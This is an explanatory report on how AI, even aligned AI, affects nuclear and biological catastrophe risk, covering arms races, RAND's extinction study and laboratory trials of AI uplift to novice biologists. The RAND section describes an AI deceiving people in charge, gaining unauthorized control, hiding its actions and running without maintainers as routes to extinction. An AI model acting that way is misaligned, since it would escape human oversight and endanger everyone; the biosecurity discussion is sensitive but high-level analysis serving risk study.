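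The same acceleration would also help defenders. MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend stockpiling protective equipment, tracking new pathogens and installing far-UVC lamps, which use ultraviolet light to disinfect indoor air. They add that richer societies tend to spend more on safety. But they expect faster progress in fields that rely on reasoning and simulation, such as computational biology, than in fields that need long trials, such as drug development. A vaccine could therefore be designed on a computer long before anyone could show that it was safe.

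MacAskill and Moorhouse think governments could not leave all of these problems to an aligned superintelligence, because some problems would arrive before it did and some solutions would no longer be available afterwards. For example, the United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed fifth of the world's future power to a one in five chance of all of it. They could agree to share power while neither knew who would win, but once one had won, it would no longer have that reason to share. Procurement rules might also stop officials from using the best AI advice during the months when they most needed it.

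### Competition and early deployment

Bostrom describes another kind of vulnerability, which does not require actors who would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves. If only one in a million governments would ever start a nuclear war, it would not be alarming for a handful to have nuclear weapons, but the danger grows when technology gives ordinary governments a reason to strike, such as fear that the other side will strike first.

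Competition over AI could create such reasons. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, examine the view that a country, usually the United States, should try to build AGI before its rivals. Supporters of a race typically believe that AGI is possible soon, that sole control of it would allow a country to dominate all others, that national security depends on who gets this power, and that someone else is racing or soon will be. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum at first accept all of this, and still reject racing. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

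1. AGI brings several catastrophic risks, each involving at least 100 million deaths or something comparably bad: takeover by misaligned AI, misuse of aligned AI, preventive war, a cascade of social breakdowns, and a gradual transfer of power to AI systems that individually do what people want.
2. Alignment by itself removes only the takeover by misaligned AI.
3. The other risks call for political and social remedies, such as treaties and control over who has access, which take time and public debate.
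4. A race leaves less time and encourages secrecy.
5. The winner may gain less than it hopes, because rivals can steal its models, sabotage its data centers or follow closely behind.
6. A country that races makes its rivals more likely to race.

They conclude that racing is against the racer's interest. The second premise matters most for a world with aligned AI, but it needs some qualification because only misuse and preventive war lead directly to nuclear or biological catastrophe, and the misuse they have in mind is mainly a group seizing world power. They also accept that aligned AGI might help with the remaining risks, but doubt that technical progress could solve them without political agreement.

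They illustrate the dispute with payoffs for a single state. Higher numbers are better, and only their order is supposed to matter.

| Outcome | Payoff according to supporters of racing | Payoff after Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's changes |
|---|---|---|
| Both states hold back | 3 | 3 |
| Only this state races | 4 | 3 |
| Both states race | 2 | 1 |
| Only the rival races | 0 | 0 |

With the supporters' numbers, the race is a prisoner's dilemma. A state does better by racing whatever its rival does, so both race and get 2, when they could have had 3 if both had held back. With the revised numbers, racing brings no advantage if the rival holds back, but it is still better than holding back, by 1 to 0, if the rival races. A state with any doubt about its rival should therefore still race, so the table alone does not show that holding back is wise.

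Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum fill this gap by arguing that cooperation has benefits of its own and that restraint by one side encourages restraint by the other. Suppose these benefits raise the payoff for mutual restraint from 3 to 4, and treat the payoffs as quantities rather than just rankings. A state then does better to hold back if its rival is more likely than not to hold back too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not say what a state should do if its rival is certain to race regardless.

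Part of their case is weaker if alignment succeeds. They assign a lower payoff to a mutual race partly because hurried developers might lose control of their systems. A government that trusts its engineers to prevent this has less to fear from a race and more to gain from winning one.

Rendall and colleagues (October 2026) warn that an AI race could end in defeat, war or loss of control over AI. Reliable alignment would remove most of the danger of losing control, but their argument about war does not depend on misaligned AI. First, a race speeds up military automation, which leaves leaders less time to decide in a crisis and may tempt a weaker state to automate nuclear launch decisions. The Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent. Second, because AI capabilities are hard to count, rivals may disagree about who is stronger, and one side may enter a confrontation without knowing that hackers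 have already compromised its systems. Third, each side may fear that the other is about to gain a decisive lead. Together, these conditions make a government more likely to fight when it expects to win, or to fire early because it expects to lose.

An AI system's obedience offers little protection against errors or hasty deployment. Rendall and colleagues point out that a system may miss things that people grasp intuitively, and that an enemy may find ways to trick it. A defense ministry that expects its rival to pull ahead within six months may deploy the system first and look for such faults later. Countries that take such shortcuts may gain ground, and MacAskill and Moorhouse expect more careful countries to lower their standards to keep up. Successful alignment could also make governments complacent, as Rendall and colleagues think the long absence of nuclear war has done.

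Still, they consider the overall effect of AGI on international relations very hard to predict. Several nuclear powers have promised to keep humans in control of launch decisions, and a government that distrusts its own AI has good reason to keep that promise. The argument that AI would make war more likely is most convincing for the period when military AI is good enough to deploy but nobody knows how it will behave in a real crisis.

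Some evidence also suggests that rivals can restrain themselves. In 2025, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argued that no real race to AGI had begun, because governments were investing relatively little in frontier AI, researchers still moved between countries, and developers published many of their leading models. More than a year later, Rendall and colleagues still saw less secrecy than during the nuclear arms race, and no public sign that China was trying to reach superintelligence first. The United States had even allowed Nvidia to sell some of its advanced H200 chips to China. None of this rules out secret programs. In 2024, a US congressional commission also recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" effort to acquire AGI, and such proposals could persuade China that it has to race.

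The best precedent for rivals sharing safety technology comes from the Cold War, when the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. Even without trusting Soviet leaders, the United States could see that it was safer if a rogue Soviet officer could not launch a missile. States might likewise share methods for controlling AI or for stopping terrorists from misusing it, but they have much less reason to share, or to give up, a system that can find the other side's submarines.

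### Aligned AI as a risk factor

Much of this danger is indirect. AI raises tension or shortens the time for decisions, and people then do the damage with weapons they already have. In the interview with Wiblin and colleagues, Ord calls such indirect causes risk factors and measures each by how much total existential risk over the next century would fall without it. Ord guesses that eliminating war between great powers, including the threat of it, would cut the total by about a tenth. Since Ord puts the total at one in six, that is a reduction of about one in 60, or 1.7 percentage points.

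This is about seventeen times Ord's estimate for nuclear war, so most of the harm must come through other dangers. Ord points to the extra weapons that states build and to the loss of international cooperation. For example, governments close to war might not share early news of an epidemic.

The contributions of different risk factors overlap, so they need not add up to the total risk. Abolishing nuclear weapons and abolishing great-power war would each prevent many of the same nuclear wars, so those wars count towards the contributions of both factors. EA Forum's *Existential risk factor* defines a security factor, the opposite of a risk factor, as something that makes an existential catastrophe less likely. Aligned AI could be both if it made attacks easier and vaccines quicker to develop.

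Ord also warns that the idea can make almost any cause look important. If a disaster requires two independent events, each with a 1 in 100 chance, the chance of both is 1 in 10,000. An indirect effect therefore matters most when it adds to a danger that is already large. On Ord's estimates, doubling the risk from nuclear war would add 0.1 percentage points to existential risk over the century, while raising the risk from engineered pandemics by a tenth would add 0.3.

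Great-power war is a large danger in this sense. If competition over AI made such a war 50% more likely, and the war's contribution to existential risk grew in proportion, existential risk would rise by about 0.8 percentage points, eight times Ord's total estimate for nuclear war. If AI instead halved the danger of such wars, perhaps through the better forecasting that Kreps hopes for, existential risk would fall by the same amount.

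## The case that institutions and physical limits decide the outcome

Arguments that AI would lower or raise these risks mostly assume that it will quickly change what laboratories, armies and governments can do. Some writers doubt this, because a good idea from an AI system still has to pass through experiments, factories and offices that work at their old speed. Others accept that the effects could be large, but think that whether they help or harm depends on which technologies people develop first. Slow change would give governments time to strengthen ordinary defenses, but if the order of development matters, someone has to influence it before the dangerous technologies arrive.

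### AI as normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe AI as a normal technology, a term they also apply to important technologies such as electricity and the internet. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, and people and organizations then change how they work to use them. Narayanan and Kapoor think invention could speed up enormously while the later steps stay slow, so they expect AI's main economic and social effects to take decades.

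Their main historical example is electrification. Nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central generating station, electric power had still done little for productivity. Factory owners gained much from it only after they redesigned their buildings around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers.

Caution slows adoption further where mistakes can do serious harm. The company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in real hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it had partly relied on doctors who had already spotted the problem. A health agency that knows of such failures will not quickly come to rely on a new AI system for epidemic warnings.

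Other measures suggest much faster adoption. Shaw, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies*, note that ChatGPT reached 50 million users in less than two months, while the internet took seven years. Narayanan and Kapoor object to such comparisons because trying a product is different from relying on it. They cite a study that found 40 percent of US adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of work hours. That figure is more than two years old and a poor guide to how people use today's systems. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes both that AI spreads slowly and that its progress faces strict speed limits.

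Slow adoption is a weak reason to expect less misuse. The journalist Derek Thompson accepted Narayanan and Kapoor's account of the economy, since US growth was average and unemployment was under 5 percent, but he was far more worried than they were about biological and cyber risks. In their reply, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Narayanan and Kapoor concede that an attacker does not have to wait for organizations to adapt. Slow adoption could even favor the attacker, because a sect can use a new model on the day of its release, while a health ministry may still be deciding whether its rules allow it to buy one.

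Their reassurance about biology therefore rests on physical limits. An attack still takes materials, specialized equipment and practical skill. Governments can guard these by screening orders for synthetic DNA, tracking dangerous materials and asking trusted experts to look for gaps. In the 2025 essay, they call the risk of bioweapons real, but no more an AI risk than an internet risk, because the same defenses work wherever the attacker learned the method.

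More attacks will succeed if AI increases the number of people who attempt them, even if a defense works equally well against every attacker.

Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that governments should build better defenses, and that restricting AI would buy little time because openly downloadable models are at most a few months behind the best closed ones. They admit that the US government is bad at building such defenses, which requires new laws, money and cooperation between many agencies. The case that institutions decide the outcome is therefore reassuring only where institutions are capable. In *Infinite Potential* (2026), a report on RAND crisis exercises, Shenk, Chessen and colleagues also list capabilities that Washington could develop for an AI-enabled biological emergency, including better disease surveillance and early warning. As recently as November 2026, in *The missing quadrant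 in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan called resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from harm, the most neglected defense against AI risks.

The argument covers much less of the nuclear question, because Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly leave out military AI. They do note that efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons could rely on a physical bottleneck, enriched uranium. But nuclear forces that are slow to adopt new technology can still become more vulnerable as technology around them changes quickly. Shaw and colleagues, who interviewed 32 experts for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American nonprofit, found that the weapons themselves remain fairly insulated from new technology while commercial innovation transforms their surroundings. In June 2025, for example, Ukraine launched drones from civilian trucks parked near five Russian airbases and reportedly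 hit bombers that can carry nuclear weapons.

### RAND's search for a route to extinction

A 2025 study by RAND, an American research organization, examined whether physical limits would prevent AI from causing human extinction, the most extreme case. Its lead author, Michael Vermeer, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. A scientist, an engineer and a mathematician tried to refute the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, by working out how AI might use nuclear war, pathogens or deliberate heating of the climate to kill everyone. They considered only whether an AI could do this, not whether it would want to.

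For nuclear war, they considered three ways AI might cause weapons to be used: a government puts AI into the decision chain, an AI deceives the people in charge, or an AI gains unauthorized control. They found "no plausible way" for any of these to cause human extinction. Even if all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads exploded, the blasts would not reach everyone because people are too numerous and dispersed. The fires would produce less ash than the impact that wiped out the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to contaminate all usable farmland.

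The biological result was less comforting. A pathogen that killed 99.99 percent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and the team thought a few thousand could eventually rebuild the population. But they could not rule out engineered pathogens as a route to extinction. The main obstacle was that some communities would isolate themselves, and an AI would have to find and kill them after the society that supplied its electricity had collapsed. (The climate scenario came closest to refuting the hypothesis, since a few hundred megatons of very potent greenhouse gases could make the Earth uninhabitable, but it was unclear what AI would contribute.)

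The team concluded that an AI would need all of the following:

- the objective of causing extinction;
- control over key physical systems;
- the ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing;
- the ability to keep running without human maintainers.

An aligned AI would pursue extinction only if a person gave it that objective, and few people want everyone dead, including themselves. But most of the requirements on the list matter only for extinction. A person who wanted to kill millions with a pathogen would not need an AI that could keep running after its maintainers died or deceive people into helping it. The nuclear finding also does not rule out a war that kills billions, and it is based on present stockpiles, which MacAskill and Moorhouse think could grow many times larger.

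The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns on such dangers, criticized the RAND study in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*. Its main objection is that an AI could seize power while killing very few people and decide humanity's fate later. Successful alignment would prevent that, but two other points apply even to aligned AI. First, RAND examined only three kinds of attack, and a more capable AI might find others. Second, according to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), RAND concluded that AI would need either human help or generally capable robots to act on the physical world. The Observatory replies that people can be hired. With aligned AI, the attacker is already a person, so the lack of robots is a much smaller obstacle.

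### When AI runs the laboratory

For now, laboratory work remains a limit. The epidemiologist Katelyn Jetelina writes in *What AI Can and Cannot Do in Biosecurity* (2026) that Anthropic found and banned users who had sought its model's help with work related to biological weapons. Jetelina notes that the model could help people acquire knowledge faster but could not replace the physical work, which will stay necessary "for the foreseeable future". Researchers disagree about how much of the barrier is practical skill. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, think safety assessments rely too heavily on practical skill as a barrier.

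Automated laboratories would weaken this limit, because software would direct machines that do much of the handling. They would not weaken every limit equally. Suppose a vaccine takes 100 weeks from design to large-scale supply, and AI makes first the design and then the laboratory work ten times faster.

| Stage | Weeks now | With AI design | With automated laboratories too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 10 | 1 | 1 |
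| Laboratory tests | 20 | 20 | 2 |
| Clinical trials | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Approval and production | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Total | 100 | 91 | 73 |

The vaccine arrives only about a quarter sooner, because trials, approval and manufacturing take most of the time. A project consisting only of design and laboratory work would shrink from 30 weeks to 3. Attackers do not run clinical trials or wait for approval, so faster laboratory work could cut a larger share of their time than of the defenders'.

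Automation would also create new opportunities to stop an attack. Advanced automated laboratories are likely to be expensive at first, and a few companies could check customers and refuse suspicious orders, much as DNA suppliers can. These checks would not stop a state weapons program with its own laboratory, and they would become less effective if the equipment became cheap enough for anyone to buy. Physical limits would then mainly restrict access to things software cannot supply, such as enriched uranium.

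### Choosing which technologies come first

Another school of thought is compatible with AI having fast, large effects. In *Differential technology development*, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022) propose that governments and funders should consider how technologies affect each other's risks and try to change the order in which they arrive. Their model is climate policy, in which governments promoted low-emission technologies as substitutes for dirtier ones. The same principle could justify funding better indoor air filters now while withholding money from research that makes viruses spread more easily.

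Timing matters because a dangerous technique can become available before protection against it does. If the technique is widely available in 2035 and the protection only in 2040, and the risk of catastrophe in between is 1 percent a year, the delay adds a total risk of about 5 percent. Bringing the protection forward or delaying the technique by five years would remove this risk without abandoning a technology for good.

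Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, has a related proposal called defensive acceleration, or "d/acc". *d/acc* (Buterin, 2025) favors speeding up technologies that help people defend themselves over those that help them cause harm, and technologies that spread power over those that give a small elite the right to decide for everyone. Buterin counts open-source vaccines among the recent successes. He also proposes legal liability for those who develop, deploy and use AI, and a mechanism for a worldwide "soft pause" in AI that would act on industrial-scale computing hardware.

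Whether a technology seems desirable can depend on how much one worries about concentrated power. Someone who cared only about reducing catastrophic risk might want Bostrom's mass surveillance system early, but it would fail Buterin's standard because it concentrates power.

### Steering under competition

Sandbrink and colleagues say that changing the relative timing of technologies, for example through research funding and regulation, is "sometimes viable". Speeding up a defense is much easier than slowing down a danger. One rich government or foundation can pay for air filters whatever its rivals do, but a delay works only if everyone who could build the dangerous technology holds back. 80,000 Hours, a careers organization, reports that the startup incubator Entrepreneur First set up a small program, inspired by Buterin's essay, to speed up defenses.

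A few sympathetic founders will not redirect a whole economy. The forum post *Reply to Vitalik on d/acc* objects that defensive acceleration depends on generations of people building only approved technologies and admiring others who do the same, even though incentives often shape what a culture admires. Subsidies and liability rules are more durable because they change what is profitable.

Competition is less likely to undermine safety when a country would suffer from its own accidents. Narayanan and Kapoor observe that countries raced to build nuclear weapons but had no comparable race in nuclear power, where an accident does most of its damage at home. Researchers at RAND count managing large-scale AI risk as one of five races between nations, because accidents and misuse could cancel out the benefits of AI. A country therefore has selfish reasons to guard against pandemics even during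 a race, but far less reason to delay a system for finding enemy missiles.

### What counts as defensive

Steering also requires knowing in advance which technologies will protect people, and Sandbrink and colleagues think such foresight, too, is only sometimes possible. Computer security is an encouraging case. Software that automatically searches programs for flaws can help attackers as well as defenders, and for years it has found flaws on a scale no human could match. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that it was nevertheless freely available and became a core defensive tool, because defenders paid for much of it, had better access to their own systems and could repair what they found. Nobody could have predicted that result from the software alone. Early computer worms also caused billions of dollars in damage before defenses improved.

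The purpose of some biological technologies is easier to judge. Clean indoor air protects people from many airborne germs, including unknown ones, and it is hard to see how a country could use it to threaten a neighbor. A model that predicts how changes to a virus affect its spread is more ambiguous, because health agencies could use it to spot dangerous variants and weapons makers could use it to design them.

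Nuclear technologies are even harder to classify as defensive or offensive. Satellites that watch for launches can give a government more confidence that it is not under attack, but sensors that track a rival's mobile missiles can help it destroy them. Even a system that only intercepts incoming warheads looks threatening to a rival, because a country that can block retaliation can strike first more safely. Fearon's doubts about disarming strikes would not reassure a government that does not share them.

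## How much AI helps people cause biological harm

The argument that AI will enable many more people to commit mass killings depends on how much a model helps someone who lacks the training. Researchers call this help uplift, which is how much better people do a task with AI than with other resources such as the internet. They have measured it in written tests, planning exercises and real laboratories. Novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices without it on computer-based biology problems, but they were no more likely to finish the work in the largest laboratory trial.

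### Why knowledge was never the only barrier

In the years before its nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway, the sect Aum Shinrikyo had scientifically trained members working on biological weapons and tried several times to spread biological agents in and around the city. Investigators know of no deaths from those attempts.

Governments have got much further, but with far more people. In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the treaty banning biological weapons, then secretly expanded its program until it employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 an accidental release from a military site in the city of Sverdlovsk killed more than 60 people. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's book *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014) argues that such programs needed not only documents and equipment but also teams who had learned by working together.

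Much of what those teams had was tacit knowledge, meaning skill that is hard to write down or teach because it comes from experience. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) distinguishes among muscle memory, unwritten expert judgment, and know-how spread across a group. A model may be able to put expert judgment into words, but it cannot give anyone muscle memory.

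Jia and colleagues at the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio think people rely too much on tacit knowledge as a barrier, because the term covers both easy and hard skills. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with a teacher or weeks without one, but needs years to learn to diagnose a failure that no manual describes. They argue that the simplest kinds of misuse need only the basic skills, and point out that American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and related fields in 2022.

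Most of those graduates learned in equipped laboratories from people who corrected their mistakes, so their number is weak evidence of how well someone would do alone. Aum's failure suggests that some training and plenty of money are not always enough, but it is also hard to interpret, because the sect worked before most of today's online teaching material existed and long before anyone could ask an AI model what had gone wrong.

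### A trial in a real laboratory

Active Site, a research organization in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran a trial from June to August 2025 to measure how much AI helps beginners with practical work in biology. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report the results in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI behind chatbots.) The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates with very little laboratory experience. Active Site randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone.

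Over eight weeks and 39 four-hour sessions, the participants attempted five tasks that together resembled the work of producing a virus. They received safety training but no technical instruction, and had to work out which materials they needed. The AI group could use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests, so the trial came close to testing a model that obeys its user and has no safeguards. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

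The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. The trial's designers made an assumption about this number before it began. A separate group of subject experts and superforecasters later forecast the number without knowing the results.

| Share of participants who succeed | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Core tasks, designers' assumption | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Core tasks, outside forecast | 27.0% | 12.0% |
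| Core tasks, actual result | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Growing cells, actual result | 68.8% | 55.3% |

Under both predictions, AI would more than double the completion rate. Four people in the AI group finished, compared with five in the internet group. If AI made no difference, a result at least this favorable to AI would occur by chance about 76 percent of the time (P = 0.759).

The trial therefore provides no evidence that AI helped people finish, but because only nine people finished, it is also weak evidence that AI did not help. If three more people in the AI group had succeeded, the group's completion rate would have been 38 percent above the internet group's instead of 21 percent below it. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are reasonably consistent with AI cutting the chance of success to about a quarter or multiplying it by about two and a half.

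Hong and colleagues calculate that if AI doubled the odds of success, raising completion from 6.6 to about 12 percent, a trial like theirs would have only a 36 percent chance of detecting the effect. If AI tripled the odds, the chance would be 73 percent.

The trial does make a very large effect unlikely. If AI had made completion five times as likely, we would expect about 25 people in the AI group to have finished. But a doubling could still matter a great deal. In the earlier illustration of many potential attackers, doubling the number of capable people from 10,000 to 20,000 raises the yearly risk from 9.5 to about 18 percent if every attack succeeds.

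The partial results favor the AI group somewhat more. It had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks, and a larger share of its members completed each of 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. It also succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. Among people who attended nearly every session, 79.7 percent of the AI group completed that task, compared with 62.5 percent of the internet group (P = 0.025).

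That last result deserves some caution because the researchers compared the groups on four separate tasks. If AI had no effect, four independent tests at the usual 5 percent threshold would still give at least one false alarm about 19 percent of the time. The researchers also pooled all the tasks in a statistical model chosen after the trial. They estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent range of 0.74 to 2.62. The best guess is therefore a modest benefit, but no benefit is still quite possible.

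The trial was easier than a real attempt in that participants had a fully equipped laboratory and a stock of materials, some tasks were simplified, and nobody had to combine the tasks into one project. It was harder in that participants had only eight weeks and could not study at home. Even without AI, five people completed the core tasks using only the internet for help.

Earlier hands-on studies were much smaller. In a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research center, ten employees with no lab experience attempted a procedure lasting several days, some with an AI model and some with only the internet. The AI users did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant, and a sample of ten is too small to detect anything but a very large effect.

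### Larger gains at the computer

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested novices on problems that people can solve without a laboratory. Ten participants from fields such as English and philosophy answered written questions, sometimes with AI and sometimes without. Another 47, who had scientific or technical backgrounds and some programming experience, mostly did one long task each, either with or without AI. Participants had up to 13 hours for the most demanding tasks.

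Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95 percent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Experts who could use the internet but not AI had also worked on four of the eight sets of problems. Novices with AI beat the experts on three of these four sets.

The study's sample was small, participants knew which condition they were in, and a few of them found some of the test questions online. But even the bottom of the confidence interval is a large effect. It is also above the best estimate from the laboratory trial, though that trial measured something different.

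The models often did better alone than the novices did with the models' help. A person who doesn't know the field may reject a correct answer or ask a poor question. Most participants (89.6 percent) reported little difficulty getting the information they wanted, even though the models had their normal safeguards.

Tests of models working alone support the same conclusion. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, notes that in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94 percent of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. According to EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026), the British government's AI Security Institute found in December 2025 that leading models exceeded its expert benchmark on open-ended biology questions. The models still had trouble completing a longer design task, and the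 institute cautioned that results from controlled tests might not apply to real work.

More recent tests measure whether models can carry out whole tasks using software tools. *ABC-Bench* (2026) reports that leading models match or exceed experts on tasks that combine biology with programming. In one practical test, a model wrote instructions for a laboratory robot, which successfully carried out a DNA procedure.

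Older studies found that AI helped much less. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the evidence, describes an OpenAI study in which 100 people answered questions about creating a biological threat. Those with GPT-4 did at most slightly better than those with the internet alone, and the difference was not statistically significant. In a RAND exercise, teams wrote attack plans with or without AI, and the plans were about equally viable. Both studies used models that are now far out of date, so their results are a poor guide to current risk.

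Developers have had to decide on safeguards before the evidence was clear. The International AI Safety Report 2026, written by a large international panel of researchers, says that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. A company that waits for a conclusive laboratory trial before adding safeguards will have released the model long before the results arrive.

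### Why the two kinds of result diverge

The age of the models cannot explain the difference, because Hong et al. and Zhang et al. used largely the same generation, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary on both papers, calls them the most rigorous attempts yet to base the debate on evidence.

The need for manual skill can explain at most part of why AI helped people less in the laboratory trial than on tests, even if AI advice does little to improve that skill. Suppose that a project succeeds only if the plan is right and the person carries it out well, and that these are independent. If AI makes a right plan four times as likely, it also makes success four times as likely, however hard the manual work is. Success in the laboratory trial did not rise by nearly that much. So either AI improved people's plans there much less than it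 improved their test answers, or the internet group, with eight weeks and unlimited attempts, also worked out most of the plans.

In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) found that AI often did fail at planning. They reviewed the AI group's conversations and laboratory notebooks for one task, which began with choosing components, a step that required no manual skill. The original analysis counted 56 people who had requested the right components, but many had requested several sets, and some then used the wrong ones. By the new count, only 29 people both used the right components and chose a method that could have worked.

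Twelve of the 77 people in the AI group completed this task. That is 21 percent of the 56 who seemed to reach the practical stage, but 41 percent of the 29 who had a workable plan. Manual skill was therefore probably a smaller obstacle than the trial first suggested, and bad advice a bigger one. The 41 percent may be too high an estimate for everyone, because people who planned well may also have done the manual work more carefully.

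Test questions also leave out some of the difficulty a beginner would face, because experts write them in technical language and include the details a model needs. A beginner with a failed experiment may not know which details matter or notice when the answer is wrong. In the trial, people who used AI more did no better at growing cells, and 40 percent of the AI group never uploaded a picture of their work. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because many laboratory skills are easier to learn by watching someone.

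The AI users also became less confident in AI during the trial, while people in the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped them. A would-be attacker who overestimates AI might try and fail, giving the police a chance to notice. But someone who would never have tried without AI might also succeed.

### Experts and states

Trials with novices could miss most of the danger if AI mainly helps people who already know biology. In 2001, letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States. The FBI concluded that a scientist at an army biodefense laboratory had sent them, although a National Academies review found that the scientific evidence alone could not prove where the anthrax came from. If the FBI was right, the attacker already had the training and laboratory access that novices lack.

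Suppose 1,000 novices and 10 experienced biologists each try to start an epidemic, and each novice has a 0.1 percent chance of success while each biologist has a 10 percent chance. Each group would produce one success on average. If AI doubles the biologists' chances but doesn't help the novices, the expected number of successes rises from two to three, and a trial that tested only novices would not detect the increase.

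Experts seem to gain from AI, at least on written tasks. In OpenAI's study, GPT-4 raised the accuracy of biologists with doctorates by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and that of students by 0.25 points, though neither gain was statistically significant. Anthropic reported in 2026 that biologists with doctorates who used a much newer model scored 0.64 out of 1 on written planning tasks, compared with 0.37 for those with only the internet. This difference was statistically significant, but graders considered none of the plans fully viable.

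Experts can ask precise questions and spot bad answers, which should make AI more useful to them, but they also have less to learn. No published laboratory trial has measured the net effect, because all the hands-on trials so far have used novices.

AI might make experts more likely to succeed and also help them do something worse than novices could. A novice who follows AI advice will most likely try to repeat what others have done, while an experienced team might use the same model to solve unsolved research problems. AI's help to experts therefore matters more for the risk of extinction than for the number of small attacks.

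The case for worrying about novices is that there are far more of them than security services can watch. In October 2026, Ken McCallum, the head of Britain's domestic security service MI5, said his greatest concern about AI misuse was that terrorists might develop biological weapons or even create new pathogens (Reuters, *Factbox-MI5 chief lists Iran, Russia, AI and terrorists among threats to UK*, 2026). He also worried about "comparatively low sophistication actors" gaining new abilities, but said the biological danger had not yet materialized (CNN, *UK in ‘new era of national security’ as AI supercharges rising threats*, 2026).

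MI5 may know things that academic researchers do not. It has caught potential attackers who used AI to try to improve their reconnaissance and methods of attack. But these public accounts of the speech mention no biological plot, so the speech is better evidence of MI5's fears than of what AI can do. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that people had used its model for biological work with potential weapons applications, but it did not claim that they meant harm.

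States need AI less than anyone else, since they can hire biologists and build laboratories. They also have a reason to avoid pandemic weapons, which would endanger their own people. But if a government wants such weapons anyway, AI could reduce the number of scientists it has to employ, which would save money and make the program easier to hide. Western governments learned much of what they knew about the Soviet biological weapons program from scientists who defected, and a smaller program has fewer potential defectors.

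### What newer models change

The models in the laboratory trial are now about a year and a half old. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants, and that they handle badly written questions better. They therefore expect a new trial could find more uplift. They could not estimate how much more, because they tested the models' advice and not what novices would do with it.

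If bad advice was the main problem, better models should have removed much of it. Among people with a workable plan, 41 percent succeeded. If newer models had given such a plan to all 60 people who requested materials, and the same share had succeeded, about 25 might have completed the task instead of 12. This estimate covers only one of the three core tasks, and it is an upper estimate because people who planned badly may also have worked less carefully.

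Automation could also reduce the need for manual laboratory skill. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) discusses AutoDNA, a laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University in which AI agents turn ordinary written requests into experiments and operate the equipment. People still built the laboratory, prepared the supplies, fixed some equipment failures and interpreted some of the results. The demonstrations did not involve living cells or animals. Turner points out that the work does not establish that novices could do anything dangerous with such a system, or measure how much it would help them.

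Anyone can get advice from a model without safeguards, but using someone else's automated laboratory requires the owner's permission. For now, better advice is therefore probably the more urgent concern with lone attackers, while automation matters more with states or companies that can afford their own machines.

### The study that would settle the dispute

A useful trial would repeat Active Site's design with current models and harmless stand-in tasks, and would add people with more training. It would need at least three levels of experience, such as beginners, recent biology graduates and working scientists, with AI access assigned at random within each level. If beginners still gained little from AI while graduates gained a lot, developers and governments would know that beginners had been the wrong group to test.

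The trial would also need many more successes. If 6.6 percent of the internet group finishes, researchers would need about 250 people in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting that AI doubled the completion rate. Making the trial longer may be cheaper than making it larger. If participants had enough time for 20 percent to finish without AI, about 65 people in each group would be enough to detect a doubling to 40 percent.

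Researchers could test whether AI helps with hands-on work as well as planning by giving a third group a correct written plan and no AI. If that group did as well as the AI users, AI would be helping mainly with planning. If the AI users did better, AI would also be helping people recover from practical mistakes, the part of tacit knowledge that is supposed to be hardest to pass on in words.

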